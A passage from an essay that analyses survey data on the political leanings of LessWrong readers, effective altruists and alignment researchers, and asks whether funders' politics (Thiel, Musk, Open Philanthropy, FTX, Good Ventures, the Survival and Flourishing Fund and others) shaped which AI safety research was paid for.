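| LessWrong 2023 | 493 | "Which of these labels do you most identify with?"; no write-in | Liberal 32.3%, social democratic 22.3%, socialist 6.3% | 25.2% | 3.2% |
| EA Survey 2024 | 2,078 | A left-to-right scale, with "libertarian" as a separate choice | 70% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
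| AE Studio 2024, alignment researchers | About 125 | Progressive "to some extent", conservative or other views | About 55% | Not separate | 4 people |
| AE Studio 2024, other effective altruists | About 250 | The same | About 80% | Not separate | 2 people |

The 2011 and 2012 percentages include the about 3% of respondents who skipped the question, while those for 2022 and 2023 exclude people who skipped it. The 2022 and 2023 lists also had small left-wing categories, such as greens, that the table omits.

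Conservatives are rare in every row. Libertarians make up between a quarter and a third of LessWrong respondents but only about one in fourteen effective altruists. Libertarians and anarchists were the majority in the 2002 Extropian poll. By 2011, according to *2011 Survey Results*, liberals and socialists were the majority on LessWrong and outnumbered libertarians by almost two to one. These were different communities, so the figures do not show that anybody changed their mind. But if the field's readership ever had a libertarian majority, that majority was gone before *Superintelligence* came out and before most of the funding arrived.

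### Did LessWrong become less libertarian?

The libertarian share on LessWrong fell from 33.9% in 2022 (56 of 165 people) to 25.2% in 2023 (124 of 493). Part of that could be luck in who happened to answer. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives:

- 2022: 0.339 ± 1.96 × √(0.339 × 0.661/165) = 0.339 ± 0.072, or 26.7% to 41.2%.
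- 2023: 0.252 ± 1.96 × √(0.252 × 0.748/493) = 0.252 ± 0.038, or 21.3% to 29.0%.

The intervals overlap, but this does not rule out a statistically significant difference, so it is better to calculate the difference itself. The fall was 8.8 percentage points, plus or minus 8.2. On these assumptions, some real decline is likely, but it could be anything from under one point to 17.

The assumptions are generous, because neither sample was random. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 172 of that year's 186 respondents answered in the first week. In 2023 the organiser advertised much more widely. About 17% of respondents found the link on the chat service Discord, and a mention on two podcasts caused a bigger one-day jump in responses than a banner on LessWrong's front page. Nearly two thirds of the 2023 respondents said they had never taken a LessWrong survey before. This change in who answered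 could alone account for the fall.

The list of options also changed. In 2022 the organiser mistakenly let people type their own answer under "Other", and ten did. A year later the organiser removed this option, found that "liberal" had become the most common answer, and concluded that the write-ins had probably been splitting the vote. But there were too few write-ins to explain the change on their own. If all ten had chosen "liberal", there would have been 55 liberals, one fewer than the 56 libertarians. Leaving the ten out of the 2022 total raises the libertarian share to 36.1% and makes the fall 11 points instead of 9.

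An earlier change of wording had a bigger effect. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 27.5% of respondents chose "socialist". In 2014, after the organiser replaced that label with "social democratic", 38.9% chose the new one, while the liberal share fell from 36% to 27.7%. The increase probably came mostly from people who would otherwise have called themselves liberals, rather than from a swing to the left, since the two groups' combined share rose only from 63.5% to 66.6%. The libertarian share fell by five points over the same period. The milder label may also explain some of that drop, since a person who wants both free markets and a welfare state might reject "socialist" but accept "social democratic".

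Adding up liberals, socialists and social democrats avoids most of this problem. Their combined share was 61% in 2011, 64% in 2012, 67% in 2014, 50% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The 2022 figure stands out, but that year had the smallest sample, and the 2011 and 2023 figures are almost the same.

The 2014 and 2022 surveys also asked about policy without using political labels. Respondents said on a scale from 1 (lower) to 5 (higher) what should happen to taxes and the minimum wage. Between the two surveys, the average fell from 3.14 to 2.7 for taxes and from 3.21 to 2.8 for the minimum wage. With 163 answers in 2022, the margin of error is about 0.2. The 2022 respondents therefore held more right-leaning economic views than the 2014 respondents, and the libertarian share in 2022 was not just a product of the wording. These results don't show whether LessWrong's readers as a whole had changed or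 only the small part of them who took the survey.

### What "libertarian" meant on LessWrong

The 2022 respondents wanted slightly lower taxes but favoured a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, with an average of 3.7 out of 5. They strongly favoured open immigration, at 4.1. Of the Americans who gave a party, 36 chose the Democrats and one chose the Libertarian Party. The averages cover everyone who answered, so they can't show what the libertarians thought. Libertarians were the largest single group, but the respondents as a whole did not want a minimal state.

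A smaller reader poll from around 2012 used finer categories. The most popular, chosen by 31% of about 120 people, grouped left libertarians with moderate liberals from outside the United States and "liberaltarians", who mix liberal and libertarian ideas. Only 9% chose the category for people who want no state at all, or one limited to courts, police and the military. One reader discussing the results said that left libertarians accept taxes to fund a minimum level of welfare, whereas right libertarians do not. The poll's largest category is too broad to show how many LessWrong libertarians were of each kind. Still, Max More's ideal of a society coordinated by markets was probably a minority view even among people who chose the label he might have chosen.

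Readers complained about the labels for years, but the organisers kept them, mainly to compare one year with the next. *SSC Survey*, a questionnaire for readers of Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, used descriptions that matched LessWrong's and told respondents not to complain, because the descriptions "can't be changed at this point". Half of LessWrong's respondents live outside the United States, and in some other countries "liberal" can mean something close to "libertarian". A European who supports free trade and low taxes might choose either label.

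### Effective altruists moved towards the centre

In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right. The centre-left share has grown steadily since 2014. The libertarian share fell after the first few editions and has been roughly constant since. The share who chose "left" fell between 2022 and 2024, although one reader pointed out that the 2022 figure had been unusually high.

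Another reader suspected that left-wing members had quit after the movement's scandals. The organisers could test this by matching people's answers across years, since most respondents had logged in or given an email address. The left was not much more likely to drop out of the survey than the centre-left or centre. About 77% of the people who chose "left" in 2022 did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. The right and centre-right lost slightly more, at 83% and 85%, but those groups started with only 18 and 61 people. Someone who did not reappear may have left the movement or just skipped the survey.

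Some of the people who answered twice changed their political label. Of the 228 tracked respondents who chose "left" in 2022, 154 chose it again, 61 (about 27%) moved to "centre-left", and one became a libertarian. Of the 292 who started on the centre-left, 32 moved to the centre and seven (about 2%) moved to the left. If people were simply unsure whether "left" or "centre-left" fitted them, similar proportions should have moved each way. They did not, so many of those who moved from left to centre-left probably did become more moderate.

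Some people in this community therefore do change their politics, so researchers can apply one of the tests for political influence by checking whether those people then choose different problems. The EA Survey also asks which causes people favour, so the same matched answers could show whether the 61 people who moved to the centre-left changed their priorities too. The results would describe people who fill in such surveys, who may not represent the whole movement. The organisers say nobody knows its true make-up, and they suspect less engaged members are less likely to respond.

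### Alignment researchers compared with other effective altruists

AE Studio wrote one questionnaire for technical alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. It recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. To be eligible, researchers had to have a current grant, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

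About 55% of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. The same interval formula gives 46% to 64% for the researchers and 75% to 85% for the effective altruists, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Four of the 125 researchers (3%) and two of the effective altruists were conservative. With so few people, the true share among researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. AE Studio warned that having so few conservatives could cause problems for a field that increasingly tries to influence policy.

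About 42% of the researchers were neither progressive nor conservative. They held a range of views, not all of them libertarian, and the company grouped many unusual write-in answers as "Other".

The two groups also differ in gender and age, which might affect their politics. Women made up about 10% of the researchers and 33% of the effective altruists, and women in these communities may be more progressive than men. If that difference is as large as 30 percentage points, gender would account for 0.23 × 30, or about 7, of the 25 points between the groups. Age might explain some of the rest, since most of the researchers were under 30 and most of the effective altruists were over 30, though one might expect the younger group to be more progressive.

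The company also measured moral values with a version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to find out what people consider morally important. This version has scales for traditionalism (respect for authority and custom), compassion (fairness and care for vulnerable people), and liberty (personal freedom, resistance to excessive government control, and the right to personal wealth). Both groups scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion than the researchers did.

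On liberty, both groups were spread fairly evenly around the middle of the scale. The researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and the effective altruists slightly away from it, a difference AE Studio reports as statistically significant. This is the best evidence that alignment researchers are somewhat more sympathetic to libertarian ideas than effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of their funding. But the evidence is weak, because the skews are slight and the scale mixes personal freedom with economic freedom. A progressive who supports drug legalisation and dislikes surveillance could score fairly high.

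One reader, who had given up on the questionnaire because it was long, doubted that the respondents were typical alignment researchers. The reader expected the people who finished it to be more junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and the respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. So the respondents were not mostly hobbyists. But a researcher who never reads LessWrong would probably not have seen the invitation, and LessWrong readers may have different politics from other people in machine learning.

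We can learn little about the founders from this sample. More than half of the respondents were under 30 in early 2024, so they were at most 14 when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff in 2008, as the first arguments about AI risk were taking shape. They entered a field that already had its problems and vocabulary. In free-text answers, which the company condensed with a language model's help, some respondents described the community as small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. If they are right, newcomers could keep working on the problems a founder chose without sharing the founder's politics.

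Effective altruists' own priorities also differed from what the movement funded. They rated global health, animal welfare and effective giving as more promising than work on AI risk, but expected the rest of the community to put AI risk and other existential risks first. AE Studio noted that funding was closer to this mistaken prediction than to members' own views, and suggested that people were inferring the community's priorities from those of large funders such as Open Philanthropy. Even an accurate survey of members' politics could therefore be a poor guide to the movement's research.

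### Did people with different politics fear different things?

A survey can connect politics with problem choice only if it records both for the same person. The closest early example is an analysis that a reader posted below *2011 Survey Results*. Respondents to that survey picked the existential risk they feared most. Engineered pandemics came first with 17.8%, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.5% and nuclear war with 13.9%. The results also list economic or political collapse, but nothing like a lasting dictatorship, so respondents who most feared concentration of power had no obvious way to record it.

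The reader combined three measures of how closely 822 respondents were tied to LessWrong: the points other users had awarded them, how much they had read of Yudkowsky's long series of essays known as the Sequences, and how long they had been in the community. People with stronger ties were more likely to be libertarian, less likely to be socialist, and more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk.

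The evidence that libertarian politics and fear of AI went together is weaker once the three measures of engagement are separated. When the reader left out time in the community and used only points and reading, more engaged members were still more worried about AI but no longer clearly more libertarian. The reader suggested that people who had joined early were more libertarian because LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. Perhaps the Sequences persuaded readers of different political views, or perhaps people who already feared AI were keener to read them. Neither explanation depends on readers being libertarian. A better test would directly compare what libertarians and socialists feared, which this analysis did not do.

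AE Studio linked a political value, liberty, to views on pausing or slowing AI development. More than 60% of the alignment researchers it surveyed supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown. The company then tried to predict each researcher's position from their personality and moral values, using a random forest, a program that builds many small decision trees from different parts of the data and combines their predictions. The results were better than chance, and the liberty score contributed more to them than any other trait.

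This result is suggestive, but it does not establish that people who value liberty oppose a pause, because the ranking does not show the direction of the relationship. The best predictor can also be weak if the others are weaker. The same method ranked self-control as the best predictor of whether people saw promise in research on controlling AI, which seems more likely to be a coincidence of wording than a psychological finding. The statement about a pause also did not specify who would enforce it. A researcher might welcome an agreement among companies but reject a government ban, and beliefs about liberty should matter most for a ban.

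These findings don't cover the topics that the field is supposed to have neglected. AE Studio asked researchers to rate technical directions such as interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and evaluations, which test what a model can do. It didn't ask for similar ratings of wages or concentration of power, so the answers can't show whether the progressives in the sample cared more about either, as one might expect in a mostly left-leaning field.

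Differences in wording can even make a community whose favourite subject is AI look unconcerned about it. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex, with the American public. The public answered a question about whether AI would take over many human jobs, while the blog's readers answered one about existential risk. This difference can make the public seem more worried about AI. A survey would have to ask the readers the jobs question to find out whether the libertarians among them worry less about jobs than the left-leaning readers do.

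## Did funders' politics change what was paid for?

A handful of donors paid for most of the early work on AI safety, so one donor's preferences could in principle decide which problems anyone worked on. The donors included a libertarian, a self-described moderate and a couple who gave millions of dollars to help the Democrats. If their politics influenced what they funded, their grants should differ in ways that match their views.

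### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to the Singularity Institute in 2006. The Institute later listed him among its largest donors, with about $1.6 million in gifts. In a 2009 essay, "The Education of a Libertarian", he wrote that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. He hoped technology would open up places beyond the reach of politics, such as the internet, outer space and settlements at sea.

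Thiel's money supported the Singularity Institute and its annual conference, and the Institute's staff decided what to study. Yudkowsky wrote his main early texts before the gifts, so Thiel was paying for an agenda that already existed. It would have been an odd agenda for a libertarian to choose on political grounds, since it aimed at a single system with authority over everybody. Thiel's politics are easier to see in his 2008 gift of $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build floating communities with their own laws.

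Thiel's gifts could still have affected the field by keeping one small group going when few others would pay for it. If a donor with other interests had supported Hibbard's plan for a regulator, there might have been two research programmes in 2010. But Thiel's gifts could have kept the group going whatever his politics were.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity in Boston that worked on risks from powerful technologies. He said he was responding to an open letter in which leading AI researchers called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk had donated to both political parties up to then, and in 2018 he described himself as a registered independent and a moderate. He moved to the right years after the grants went out.

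The Future of Life Institute published a call for proposals and had experts review the applications, much as American government science agencies do. Musk did not choose the projects himself. From the start, the list of topics included forecasting the labour market, labour policy, and how a society with little employment could flourish. The organisers expected about half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics together, and 15% to education, but the final split would depend on the number and quality of the applications.

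More than 300 researchers and research groups applied, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The reviewers chose 37. Open Philanthropy, which had followed the reviews closely, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant*. This brought the total to about $7 million.

The table sorts the 37 grants by subject. It uses the actual amounts for nine of them, which total about $2.6 million. For the other 28, it uses an equal share of the remaining $4.4 million, or about $159,000 each, so most of the dollar figures are estimates. The economics figure is exact apart from rounding.

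| Subject | Grants | Dollars | Share of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 25 | $4.2 million | 59% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | $1.9 million | 27% |
| Law, policy and ethics | 4 | $0.6 million | 9% |
| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | $0.2 million | 3% |
| Economics and labour | 2 | $0.15 million | 2% |

Both economics grants were small. Michael Webb, an economist at Stanford, received $76,318 to study a problem with automated economies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimal Transition to the AI Economy*, more people need support as machines replace workers, but the taxes that pay for this support may discourage the effort that technological progress still depends on. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. For comparison, Stuart Russell's project on teaching machines what people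 value received $342,727, according to the institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*.

The law and policy group contains a project on who is liable when autonomous systems cause harm, another on a code of ethics for AI researchers, a series of workshops on responsible development, and a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. The weapons study received about $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The strategy group contains two projects that modelled how people might build superintelligence and which safety work to fund first. It also contains AI Impacts, a forecasting project that received $49,310 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*), and the largest grant of the round, $1.5 million for a research centre under Nick Bostrom.

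Some grants could go in more than one group:

- **Bostrom's centre** was supposed to study AI policy. It counts as strategy here because the call asked such centres to forecast how AI would develop under different policies. Moving it would raise law and policy to $2.1 million and cut strategy to about $0.4 million.
- **Three projects on building ethics into machines** count as technical, because the researchers proposed to write algorithms. Moving them would raise law, policy and ethics from 9% to 16% of the money.
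- **A project on AI threats to the financial system** also counts as technical. Moving it would double the economics share to about 4%.

Economics and labour remain the smallest group, or close to it, however one sorts the doubtful cases. But the call gives no reason to think Musk's politics were the cause. The programme he paid for explicitly invited labour research, and reviewers then gave that subject about 2% of the money. Economists may have sent few proposals to a programme that AI researchers had publicised, or reviewers may have rejected many. The published grants don't show what the unsuccessful applicants proposed, so there is no way to tell from them which happened.

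Two of the programme's rules also worked against labour economics. Reviewers gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities. They also looked for work that would otherwise go unfunded, and according to the call, a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor candidate for the National Science Foundation. Researchers proposing a standard study of automation and wages could apply elsewhere, but those working on proofs about whether an AI can trust its own successor had very few other options.

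The Institute's later grants covered different subjects. It named its next round the *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Its *2025 Grants* included money for a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. By then the Institute had a new main donor, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who had given it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. The change of donor may have mattered, but AI companies had also become far richer and more powerful in the ten years to 2025, which is reason enough to study them.

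### Open Philanthropy's order of priorities

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than Musk. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The LessWrong writer Stephen McAleese estimated that its AI safety grants totaled about $336 million by 2023.

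In September 2016 its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, published a post called "Compelled to Act", in which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, committed $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats win that year's elections. He wrote that they had always voted for the Democratic nominee for president, but had considered themselves independent and had never endorsed a candidate before.

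Open Philanthropy's published priorities suggest that its donors' party politics did not determine which problems it chose. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, described three kinds of risk from advanced AI. The first was accidents, in which a powerful system pursues the wrong goal. The second was misuse, including by authoritarians and others who seek power. The third was harm from the widespread use of AI, and his main example was automation that leaves many people with worse jobs and makes society more unequal. He wrote that the foundation was tentatively less likely to work on this third kind, although its donors' party politics would have predicted an early interest in jobs and inequality.

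Open Philanthropy gave AI's effects on workers a lower priority than accidents and misuse, even though its donors were about to spend $20 million on Democratic campaigns. Its usual method of choosing causes explains this better than its donors' party does. It asked how much was at stake, how few others were working on the problem, and whether money could help. Governments and economists already studied automation, while almost nobody studied how to control a superintelligent machine.

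The method involves some political judgment, since someone has to decide how bad mass unemployment would be compared with extinction. But a conservative who believed that AI might kill everyone could have produced the same ranking. In 2016, Karnofsky also named the use of AI by people seeking power as a reason to act, so a lack of grants on that subject would not mean the foundation had never considered it.

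Open Philanthropy also paid for a dissenting view. In 2016 it gave George Mason University about $277,000 so that Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the takeoff debate, could study AI scenarios.

### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees lost money they were expecting.

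Bankman-Fried's recorded political donations went mostly to Democrats. After the bankruptcy, he told the interviewer Tiffany Fong that he had given about as much to Republicans through channels that hid his name. He said he hid those donations because reporters would have attacked him for them. He later went to prison for fraud, so his word is weak evidence. But if he told the truth, public records give a misleading picture of the politics of one of the field's largest donors.

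The collapse also shows how much funding a field with so few donors can lose at once. Because the bankruptcy cut off money for every subject at the same time, it can't be used to tell how the funders' politics affected their grants.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would withdraw from several areas it had supported on Open Philanthropy's advice. Over the following months, people argued in public comments about what this meant. Oliver Habryka gave the most detailed account. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and Lightcone was one of the groups that could no longer get Good Ventures' money.

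Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre. He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party and his wish to avoid association with anything that looked right-wing. In a fundraising appeal that November he listed what he believed Good Ventures would no longer pay for. The list included:

- Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
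- organisations of the rationalist community, such as Lightcone and MIRI
- research on whether digital minds could have feelings
- outreach to high-school students

Habryka also objected to how Good Ventures had described the change. He argued that a funder leaving a cause should still be willing to support an organisation's other work, but that Good Ventures had ruled out whole organisations because of their associations, whatever the project. He expected grantees to learn what was acceptable without being told, since those who didn't would lose their funding.

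Another commenter, who worked on AI policy and disagreed with Habryka about much else, also thought the foundation avoided right-leaning work, and added that some projects it funded as bipartisan had almost no Republicans on staff. If both commenters were right, the donors' politics affected who could make the case for AI safety to conservative politicians.

Moskovitz replied publicly to Habryka that supporting projects took his time, energy and reputation as well as his money. He did not expect to live up to Habryka's values and was trying to act in line with his own. Open Philanthropy's staff described the withdrawal as their main donor's decision and remained willing to recommend such work to other donors. As one commenter remembered it, Moskovitz did not believe in building the rationalist community and also felt that funding it damaged his reputation, but he would have accepted the damage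 for work that excited him.

These motives differ, although each leads to a rejected application. A donor with an ideological objection would refuse to fund the work even if nobody found out, while one who fears for his reputation might fund it anonymously or be glad to see somebody else do so. Bankman-Fried, for example, said he was happy to fund Republicans as long as nobody knew. The recollection suggests that Moskovitz had both motives, and that he saw no reason to harm his reputation for work he disliked.

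The ban on whole organisations is more consistent with worries about reputation than with ideology. A donor who merely thought rationalist workshops were useless could still have paid the same organisation to run a technical conference. Open Philanthropy had also given money to conservatives before, including the American Conservative Union Foundation for its work on criminal justice reform, so it evidently had no fixed rule against right-wing grantees, at least then and on that subject. Still, the two motives are hard to separate when a donor wants to protect his reputation among Democrats.

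Habryka's account has weaknesses too. He was speaking for an organisation that had lost its funding, and he described several of his claims as guesses and corrected some of them. He first suggested that almost no one who had shaped the field could still get a grant, then named exceptions. He also acknowledged that the Alignment Research Center and METR, two organisations that study dangerous AI systems, had avoided the foundation's money because of personal ties between their staff and the foundation's. Others noted that Open Philanthropy listed only two people who made technical AI safety grants, so a shortage of staff could explain some of the silence. One suggested that Open Philanthropy had simply become more cautious after Karnofsky left.

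The public record can't settle the claim about right-of-centre work, because a list of grants does not show applications that were refused or never written. It can show whether the excluded groups found money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, recommended grants to all three of the organisations named in the list above:

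| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $513,500 | $1,311,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |

Most of MIRI's 2025 money and more than a third of Lightcone's came as pledges to match what other donors gave, so neither could count on the whole sum. These groups still kept working after the withdrawal, but they had to depend on a much smaller source of money. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism a single grant of $23.2 million, more than Tallinn's fund distributed in its main round that year.

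### Freedom and Fairness

Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to deal openly with the politics of its own reviewers. In 2024 it added a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track to its main competition. The rounds listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $111 million from late 2019 to the end of 2024, though that total covers more than AI and includes money from other donors.

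The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) explains why the fund gave freedom and fairness their own reviewers. The fund reasoned that some values have mostly left-wing or mostly right-wing champions, so a panel that has to agree may neglect them even if everyone would benefit. The Freedom Track sought work on free speech, on privacy and private property, and on the right of self-governing territories to regulate technology in their own way. The Fairness Track sought work on monopolies in advanced AI, on discrimination, and on giving poorer countries more say and a larger share of the benefits.

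Both announcements also warned about concentration of power. The Freedom Track's mentioned governments and corporations that use AI to suppress speech and hoard resources, and the Fairness Track's mentioned wealth and power in the hands of a privileged few. So people on either side can worry about the same danger but describe it differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks*, updated in March 2026, still says that neither track is meant to support left-leaning or right-leaning politics in general.

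The competition works as follows:

1. A group applies, and can mark its application for Freedom, Fairness, both or neither.
2. It first has to win a small advance called a speculation grant, of at least $10,000 according to Mowshowitz, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, who was a Freedom reviewer.
3. Twelve reviewers, whom the fund calls recommenders, consider the applications. Six belong to the Main Track and three to each of the others, but all of them may support any eligible application.
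4. Each recommender states how valuable extra money would be to each group, and how that value falls as the group receives more.
5. Tallinn states in the same way how much he values following each recommender's advice. Software combines all these judgements, and he can make final adjustments.

The software also creates a simulated thirteenth recommender from the average of the other twelve. The amounts recommended in the first two rounds were:

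| Recommenders | 2024 estimate | 2024 result | 2025 estimate | 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main (6) | $3–10 million | $11.78 million | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom (3) | $1–3 million | $3.29 million | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness (3) | $1–3 million | $2.26 million | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Simulated average | None | $1.69 million | None | $3.58 million |

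The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* also sorts the money by how applicants had marked their applications. Applications marked only for fairness received $3.6 million, while those marked only for freedom received $1.11 million. This reverses the order in the other 2025 figures, which look like a sharp turn towards freedom and away from fairness. Another $10.71 million went to applications marked for both, and $18.91 million to applications marked for neither.

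The two sets of figures differ because the Freedom recommenders mostly supported ordinary AI safety groups. Their largest recommendation was $1.56 million for MIRI, followed by about $1 million for PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour across different sciences, and $749,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation. None of these organisations mainly campaigns for free speech or property rights. The large total shows that Tallinn's judgements and the software gave these three people's advice a lot of weight, not that he had become more libertarian.

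The grant tables allow a better test of whether reviewers with different values choose different work. All twelve recommenders could support any eligible application, so we can measure the share of a track's money that went to applications neither of the other two tracks supported. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), that share was 93% for Fairness and 55% for Freedom. The Fairness recommenders supported an AI governance laboratory at Brown University, the work of the Berkeley professor Emma Pierson, and a group called JUSTICE, none of which received money from the Main or Freedom recommenders. In 2025 the shares were only 28% for Fairness and 14% for Freedom.

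The 2024 result is the clearest evidence in these grant records that reviewers' values affect which work gets paid for. With the same donor, in the same year and competition, a panel chosen for its commitment to fairness supported an almost entirely different set of organisations. The new tracks may also have attracted applicants who would not otherwise have applied, which is another way a funder's stated values can change a field.

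The test has limits. A recommender may give nothing to a group because another track has already met its needs, so a zero is not always a rejection. The test is also sensitive to small amounts. MIRI counts as shared in 2025 because the Main Track gave it $46,000, although the Freedom Track gave it 34 times as much. Larger budgets make such overlaps more common, which could explain some of the drop between the two years. The fund says that recommenders crossed track boundaries so often in 2025 that the distinction meant less. The recommenders were also chosen for a value rather than a party, so the result concerns beliefs about fairness and freedom.

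### The foundations behind Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its members include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. The foundations chose five subjects: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Many people place several of these foundations on the left. Ford, for example, describes inequality as the central problem it exists to fight.

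Labour is one of Humanity AI's five main subjects, but it received about 2% of the 2015 FLI grants, and Open Philanthropy ranked it below accidents and misuse. This is consistent with donors' values guiding their grants. But Moskovitz and Tuna also supported the left-of-centre party, so a position on the political spectrum is too crude to explain the difference. The foundations behind Humanity AI had funded work on labour and democracy for decades before they took up AI, and already had staff, grantees and expertise in those subjects. Open Philanthropy came to AI by asking which catastrophes other donors had overlooked.

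The comparison is also unfair to the earlier funders, because by 2025 far more people could see what AI might do to jobs. A fund from 2017 is a closer match. That January, the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and two smaller donors launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was almost as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year, and it paid for work on fairness, accountability and the effects of algorithms on the public.

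Hoffman had also been one of OpenAI's first backers in 2015. His politics presumably did not change between the two gifts, yet one went to a laboratory trying to build safe general AI and the other to Harvard internet scholars who studied present harms. The choice of institution affected the subject of the research more than the donor's politics did, because the researchers at each institution worked on the problems they cared about.

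### New money from Anthropic

The next large source of money is the staff of the AI companies. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Many employees have also made pledges, and stock-market listings would let them sell their shares for cash.

In *The Flood*, an essay about how these donors might influence American politics, Leicht writes that their political views vary widely. They include Republicans and Democrats. Some want governments to nationalise the leading laboratories, while others want the companies to be recognised as responsible stewards. Some consider job losses the most urgent problem because they could destabilise politics, while others think social and economic policy distracts from technical safety.

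Leicht doubts that the money will reflect this range, because donors can only support organisations that exist. Only a few groups in Washington have the staff, reputation and political committees to spend large sums on AI safety. They have largely settled on one strategy, which is to work with labour unions and child-safety groups and to oppose federal laws that would override stricter state ones. When two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed a bill that combined national safety rules with limits on state laws, prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

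Leicht openly favoured the bill, which may bias this account of the groups' motives. But the underlying point does not depend on the bill. A donor who wants strict rules for the most powerful systems and free markets for everything else may find no organisation that argues for both. That donor would have to found one, support the nearest alternative, or keep the money. The existing groups' alliances would then determine what the money paid for, even if most of the donors disagreed with those alliances.

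## What did the first research agendas include and leave out?

Donors can only pay for work that somebody has proposed. Five documents from 2014 to 2019 set out what the field's researchers proposed and, in most cases, how they chose their subject.

Two of the five agendas are technical. MIRI announced the first, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the theory they thought people would need before building a machine smarter than themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) instead proposed experiments on ordinary machine learning.

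Two others range more widely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gathers ideas from a 2015 conference. The list first appeared that year and was the basis for the open letter that Elon Musk cited when he gave $10 million. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out questions mainly for social scientists. The last document, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), is a blog post about how AI could go wrong and proposes no projects.

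The table shows how each document treats each topic. "Central" means it is a main topic, "mentioned" means it comes up within another topic, and "set aside" means the authors named it but left it to other people or other work.

| Document | Misaligned systems | Misuse | Concentration of power | Workers and distribution | Democratic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Central: "aligned with human interests" | Absent: the danger comes from the system's own incentives | Set aside: "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few" | Absent: nothing on jobs or wages | Absent: "the interest of all humanity" is a goal, but the public has no say in it |
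| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Central: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" | Mentioned: weapons as a "tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists" | Mentioned, but only in the word "oppressors" | Central: "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact" is the first topic | Mentioned: how experts should "engage the public" |
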